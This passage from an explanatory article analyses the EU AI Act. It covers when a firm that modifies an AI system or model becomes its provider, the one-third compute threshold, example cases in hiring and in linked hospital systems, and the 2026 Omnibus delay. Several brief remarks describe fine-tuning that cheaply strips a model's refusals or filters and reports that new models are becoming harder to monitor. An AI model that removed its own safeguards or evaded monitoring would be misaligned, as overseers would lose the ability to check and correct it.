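- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
- Publish a summary of the training data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk".

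Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

The other layer depends on use and covers "high-risk" systems, including tools for hiring, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. As Schnurr explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The provider checks that the system meets them in a conformity assessment before it goes on sale. Deployers have narrower duties, mostly about how they operate the system.

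In the hiring example, the lab has the Article 53 duties, and the Article 55 duties if its model is large enough. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer is its deployer. The Act therefore combines fairly uniform rules for labs with context-sensitive rules for firms further down the value chain.

### How another firm becomes the provider

These roles can change after the sale. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, an official text with the 2026 amendments, another firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

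1. **It puts its own name on the system.** The retailer might rebrand the vendor's hiring tool, for example. A contract can still allocate the duties differently.
2. **It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.** The retailer might add a feature that the vendor's assessment did not foresee and that affects the tool's compliance.
3. **It changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk.** The vendor might turn a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants.

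The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. This partly addresses the worry that shared responsibility leaves nobody responsible, because the law treats one firm as the provider at any time. But the new provider may know much less about the system than the original provider does, so Article 25 also requires the original provider to help.

In June, before the amendments took effect, Schnurr pointed out that nobody had defined how much help the old provider had to give the new one. The amended article is more specific. It requires the old provider to supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failures, and give the new provider targeted access for testing.

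However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A lab could do that with one sentence in the terms for its chatbot. A vendor that ignored the restriction would take on all the provider's duties without the lab's help. Schnurr notes that it is unclear where the restriction has to appear and whether the lab must back it up with technical safeguards.

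A separate paragraph may give the vendor another way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The amended text expressly includes suppliers of AI models. The paragraph has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk uses, so Schnurr finds it unclear whether a lab that has banned them would still have to cooperate.

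Open-weight labs have a different problem, because the paragraph exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a written agreement between an open-weight lab and every vendor that builds a high-risk tool on a downloaded copy of the lab's model. A standard licence might count as one, but it could hardly cover the needs of vendors the lab doesn't know about.

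The original provider may not learn that its role has changed. According to Schnurr, the Act doesn't seem to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider. It does require providers to register high-risk systems in an EU database, where the original provider might learn of the change if it checks.

### The one-third threshold for modified models

Article 25 covers systems, and the Act does not specify when changing a *model* makes a firm the provider of a new one. The European Commission filled this gap in its 2025 guidelines, which are not binding but describe how it intends to enforce the law. Under the guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. They suggest treating the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change.

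Suppose the lab trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the vendor then fine-tunes the whole model on 100 million tokens of job applications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| **The lab's original training** | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| **One-third threshold** | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| **The vendor's fine-tuning** | 4.2 × 10^19 |

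The vendor would have to do 50,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. That would take about 5 trillion tokens, far more text than any employer's applicants have written.

The guidelines use a lower threshold if the vendor doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. In the example, the lab's secrecy would make the vendor's threshold about 63 times lower. The vendor would still be far below it, but a firm that did much more training could acquire duties because the lab hadn't disclosed its compute. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that labs are especially secretive about compute.

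A firm that crosses the threshold normally has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm also takes on the Article 55 duties and must notify the European Commission. The Commission argues that a lab cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. It also acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, which it calls "primarily forward-looking".

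The main objection is that compute is a poor measure of risk. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. They imagine an organisation that trains a powerful chatbot on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, nobody has to assess the result under Article 55, because the lab that built the chatbot did not make the change. The high-risk rules don't apply either, because a general chatbot isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

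The experiments on data filtering make this more serious, since Maiwald and colleagues think fine-tuning could undo a lab's filter very cheaply. A threshold based on training compute also misses changes that involve no training, such as connecting the model to a database or rewriting its standing instructions. Williams and colleagues note that a firm can also stop fine-tuning just below the threshold.

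Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. A firm would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the scan found major new risks. For example, letting a model search an ordinary company archive would usually be fine, but letting it search a nuclear regulator's files might not be. The scan would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it would require a review of every modification, however small, and the firms that most need a careful scan may be the least likely to do one.

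Regulators could instead compare how the two models behave. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring both models on several broad capabilities and adding up the differences. If the original scored 60, 70, 50 and 80, and the modified model scored 62, 70, 65 and 79, the total difference would be 2 + 0 + 15 + 1 = 18. Regulators would have to decide how large the total must be for the modified model to count as new. Pacchiardi and colleagues think compute could replace these tests only if experiments showed that it predicted changes in behaviour.

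Their measure might also miss fine-tuning that only stops a model from refusing dangerous requests, because all four scores could stay the same. They suggest that a later version could measure a model's tendencies too, which would probably be necessary to detect the removal of safeguards.

The compute threshold is defensible because it is easy to apply. Thousands of firms fine-tune models, and most can see at once that they use far less than a third of the original compute. But the Commission seems unsure how firm the rule is. Its guidelines call the threshold "indicative", which leaves room to treat a dangerous change as significant even if it used little compute. Its *General FAQ*, however, states that firms become providers specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that relied on the FAQ would have reason to complain if the Commission later treated it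 as a provider for a change below the threshold.

### A hiring tool that keeps changing

For systems, a change is a substantial modification only if it was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or purpose. The test has no numerical threshold.

Schnurr applies this to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the vendor's assessment didn't cover these changes to the tool's purpose, data and functions, the retailer has probably become the provider and needs a new conformity assessment.

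The answer is much less clear if only one thing changes.

| Change | Possible effect | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| **The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies** | The tool affects people applying for jobs outside the original assessment | How far a purpose can expand within one listed use before it becomes a different purpose |
| **HR retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications** | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | Whether the original assessment allowed for this retraining |
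| **HR adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings** | Different applicants reach the shortlist, though the code and training data are the same | Whether ordinary use of the settings can be a substantial modification |
| **The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version** | Accuracy may change significantly | Whether the original assessment allowed for the upgrade |

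If the vendor makes the change, it remains the provider, and the only question is whether the change requires a new assessment. If HR makes the change, a routine adjustment could move the provider's duties to the retailer.

Much therefore depends on how broadly the vendor wrote the original assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines who pays for later reassessments. A vendor could save money by assessing the tool only for shop assistants with one fixed cut-off, leaving the retailer to deal with other jobs and cut-offs. A retailer with enough bargaining power should ask for a broader assessment before it buys. If the vendor tests cut-offs from 40 to 70 and states that range in the instructions, it turns part of an open-ended standard into a precise rule, and HR can move the cut-off within the range without hiring a lawyer.

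Small changes can also add up. Suppose the retailer retrains the tool ten times, and each time the share of women on the shortlist falls by one percentage point. Perhaps none of these changes is substantial, but together they could reduce that share from 50% to 40%. Schnurr suggests that the authorities could consider periodic checks on the combined effect of many small updates, though these would create more work. For hiring, checking the shortlist once a year seems a modest amount of extra work.

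A new assessment may also require less work than expected, because under the EU's general guide to product rules, a provider doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that the modification doesn't affect.

### One update among four hospital systems

The hiring cases involve one system and two firms. Schnurr also describes a hospital that links four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- **System A** estimates a patient's risk of death or serious complications before surgery.
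- **System B** uses that estimate when it suggests how much anaesthetic to give.
- **System C** monitors patients on the ward, and sends alerts sooner for those whom System A rated as high-risk.
- **System D** uses System C's results to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

The vendor of System A then retrains it on data from more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had planned for such an update in its original assessment, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the other vendors tested their systems with the old scores.

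Suppose the update lowers an elderly patient's estimated risk from 12% to 7%, and System C treats anything above 10% as high-risk. The new estimate may well be better. But System C now requires a larger change in the patient's vital signs before it alerts a nurse, even though the patient is no healthier. If System C's vendor set the alert levels to suit the old scores, the alert may come too late. System D may then suggest sending the patient home too early.

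No vendor has necessarily broken a rule. System A improved, and nobody changed the other three. Schnurr concludes that it is not obvious where the modification took place or who should be responsible for it. The hospital is the only organisation that is sure to know how the systems fit together, but it is a deployer and didn't change any of them.

To remedy this, System A's vendor could warn the hospital before an update changes the distribution of its scores. The hospital could then run recent patient records through all four systems, using both the old and new versions of System A, and ask the other vendors about any differences. A contract could require both steps. Without such a contract, the division of duties covers each product separately but not how the products affect one another. Reed and colleagues warned about this kind of combined risk.

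### A general assistant that staff use on CVs

If a company builds a recruiting tool on a general chatbot, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the chatbot's purpose. This case is fairly easy because the company chose to build a hiring tool.

Schnurr contrasts this with a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Recruiters still rank the applicants themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. It is unclear whether such use changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the company a provider. A similar question arises at a university where teachers use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark the exams by hand.

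Hacker and Holweg take the strict view that a company immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system if its HR department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if a person checks the result. They think companies can easily avoid this by making sure staff know which uses are high-risk.

That may be too optimistic. A recruiter who asks for a summary of twenty CVs may not see this as screening, though a summary that leaves out a candidate's best qualification can affect who gets an interview. On the strict view, the company could have to assess a system whose training data it has never seen. The chatbot's maker might owe the company no help under Article 25 if the maker had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

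Under the Act, a provider may classify a system on the list as not high-risk if it does only preparatory work and poses no significant risk. A system that summarises CVs might qualify, but one that ranks applicants probably would not. The provider makes this judgment itself, though an authority can later overrule it.

AI agents make the problem harder because they can start doing high-risk work that no person assigned to them. Schnurr finds Article 25 poorly suited to this.

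Schnurr chose these hypothetical cases to illustrate grey areas, so they don't show how often firms will be in doubt. Apple and Microsoft are also members of CERRE, which published the paper, and both would benefit from a narrow reading of the rules. But the gaps follow from the Act's own wording, which readers can check for themselves.

### Where the Act stands in December 2026

Most of these questions do not yet have legal consequences because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, lists the new dates for high-risk systems, and the European Commission lists the later dates for general-purpose models.

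| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| **2 August 2027** | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| **2 December 2027** | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools |
| **2 August 2028** | Rules for high-risk systems inside other products, such as surgical robots |

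The rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed linking the new start date to the availability of technical standards and guidance, but the final law sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

The Commission has begun to use its powers over models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It wants to know how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

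Several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to be ready to run its own evaluations, impose fines and, if necessary, remove models from the market. In an open letter, which Uuk summarises, they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves. The Commission would need enough expertise to check, for example, a lab's figures for compute or its test results. This is a large job, but it involves a handful of companies and one enforcer. National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and Schnurr warns that they may reach different conclusions about the same product.

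The Commission also promised guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as still to come, and it is unclear whether they have appeared since. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It has also drafted a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must carry out from December 2027, and is taking comments on it until 15 January.

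For now, the Act works rather like the developer-focused laws in the United States. The Commission can fine a lab that neglects its duties, but the vendor and the retailer don't yet have to follow the high-risk rules. The Act does ban some practices, whoever is responsible. The Omnibus added a ban, effective this month, on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

### Too complex, or too late

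Critics of the Act disagree about whether the delay went too far or failed to address the real problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and imposes excessive requirements on high-risk systems. Raposo considers the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they have mainly given the EU more time.

Schnurr's cases support a different complaint, that firms often cannot tell which duties they have. Overlapping laws add to the confusion. For example, "safety component" has a narrower meaning in the EU's machinery law than in the AI Act. The draft guidelines settle which definition decides whether a system is high-risk, but a company that makes machines with AI in them still has to work with both.

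Better guidance could remove much of the uncertainty. Many firms will retrain their tools or adjust a cut-off, so precise answers should be worth the Commission's effort to write. Schnurr recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, and points to EU guidance on medical devices, which has worked examples and a flowchart. Unusual arrangements like the hospital's four linked systems may be better left to case-by-case judgment. None of this would satisfy Raposo, because firms may still have too many duties even if they know exactly what those duties are.

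One argument against the delay starts from the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which describes existing law as "insufficient" for the problems AI may bring. It gives hiring as an example, because it may be hard to find out whether a system has treated an applicant unfairly. If that is right, the Omnibus leaves applicants with inadequate protection for another sixteen months. Older anti-discrimination laws still apply, but the new product liability rules don't cover a lost job. The duties already in force don't fill the gap either, since Article 53 doesn't require a lab to test its model for bias against job applicants.

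If the rules had started on time, however, vendors would have had to comply without finished guidance on when a change makes someone else the provider. Large vendors could have paid for advice, but small ones might have guessed or left the market. That was a good reason for some delay. The fixed dates prevent the delay from continuing indefinitely, but they also mean the duties will start in December 2027 even if the guidance isn't ready.
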